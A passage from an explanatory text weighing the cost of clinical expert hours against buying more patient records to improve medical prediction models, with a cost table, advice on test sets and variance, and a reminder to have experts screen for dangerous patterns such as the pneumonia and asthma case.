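|---|---|---|---|
| First ten expert hours, with preparation | 6,000 | 0.006 | 0.0010 |
| Next ten expert hours | 2,000 | 0.0006 | 0.0003 |
| Records of 4,000 more patients | 8,000 | 0.004 | 0.0005 |

In this case, the developer should pay for the first ten expert hours and then buy data. The second ten hours cost much less because the survey already exists, but they are still the worst value. That could change if the experts were given a different task, since those with nothing useful left to say about a model's rules might still improve its labels.

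The answer also depends on the test set. The clinicians' ratings improved the ventilator model only at the other unit, so a developer should test a model on patients like those it will be used for. Records from a second hospital may improve a model more than the same number from the first, as they did for Pike's models of deaths in intensive care.

Gains this small are hard to measure. The developer should repeat the comparison with different random samples of patients to see how much the results vary. In a dataset as small as the prostate cancer study's, this variation would be much larger than any difference between the options. Adding more patients would therefore also make it possible to tell whether the experts were helping.

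Some expert time should be left out of this calculation. The doctors' most valuable contribution to the pneumonia project was their warning about asthma, which would probably have counted as a loss. A developer whose model could harm people should first pay experts to look for dangerous patterns, and only then compare the price of further hours with the price of data.
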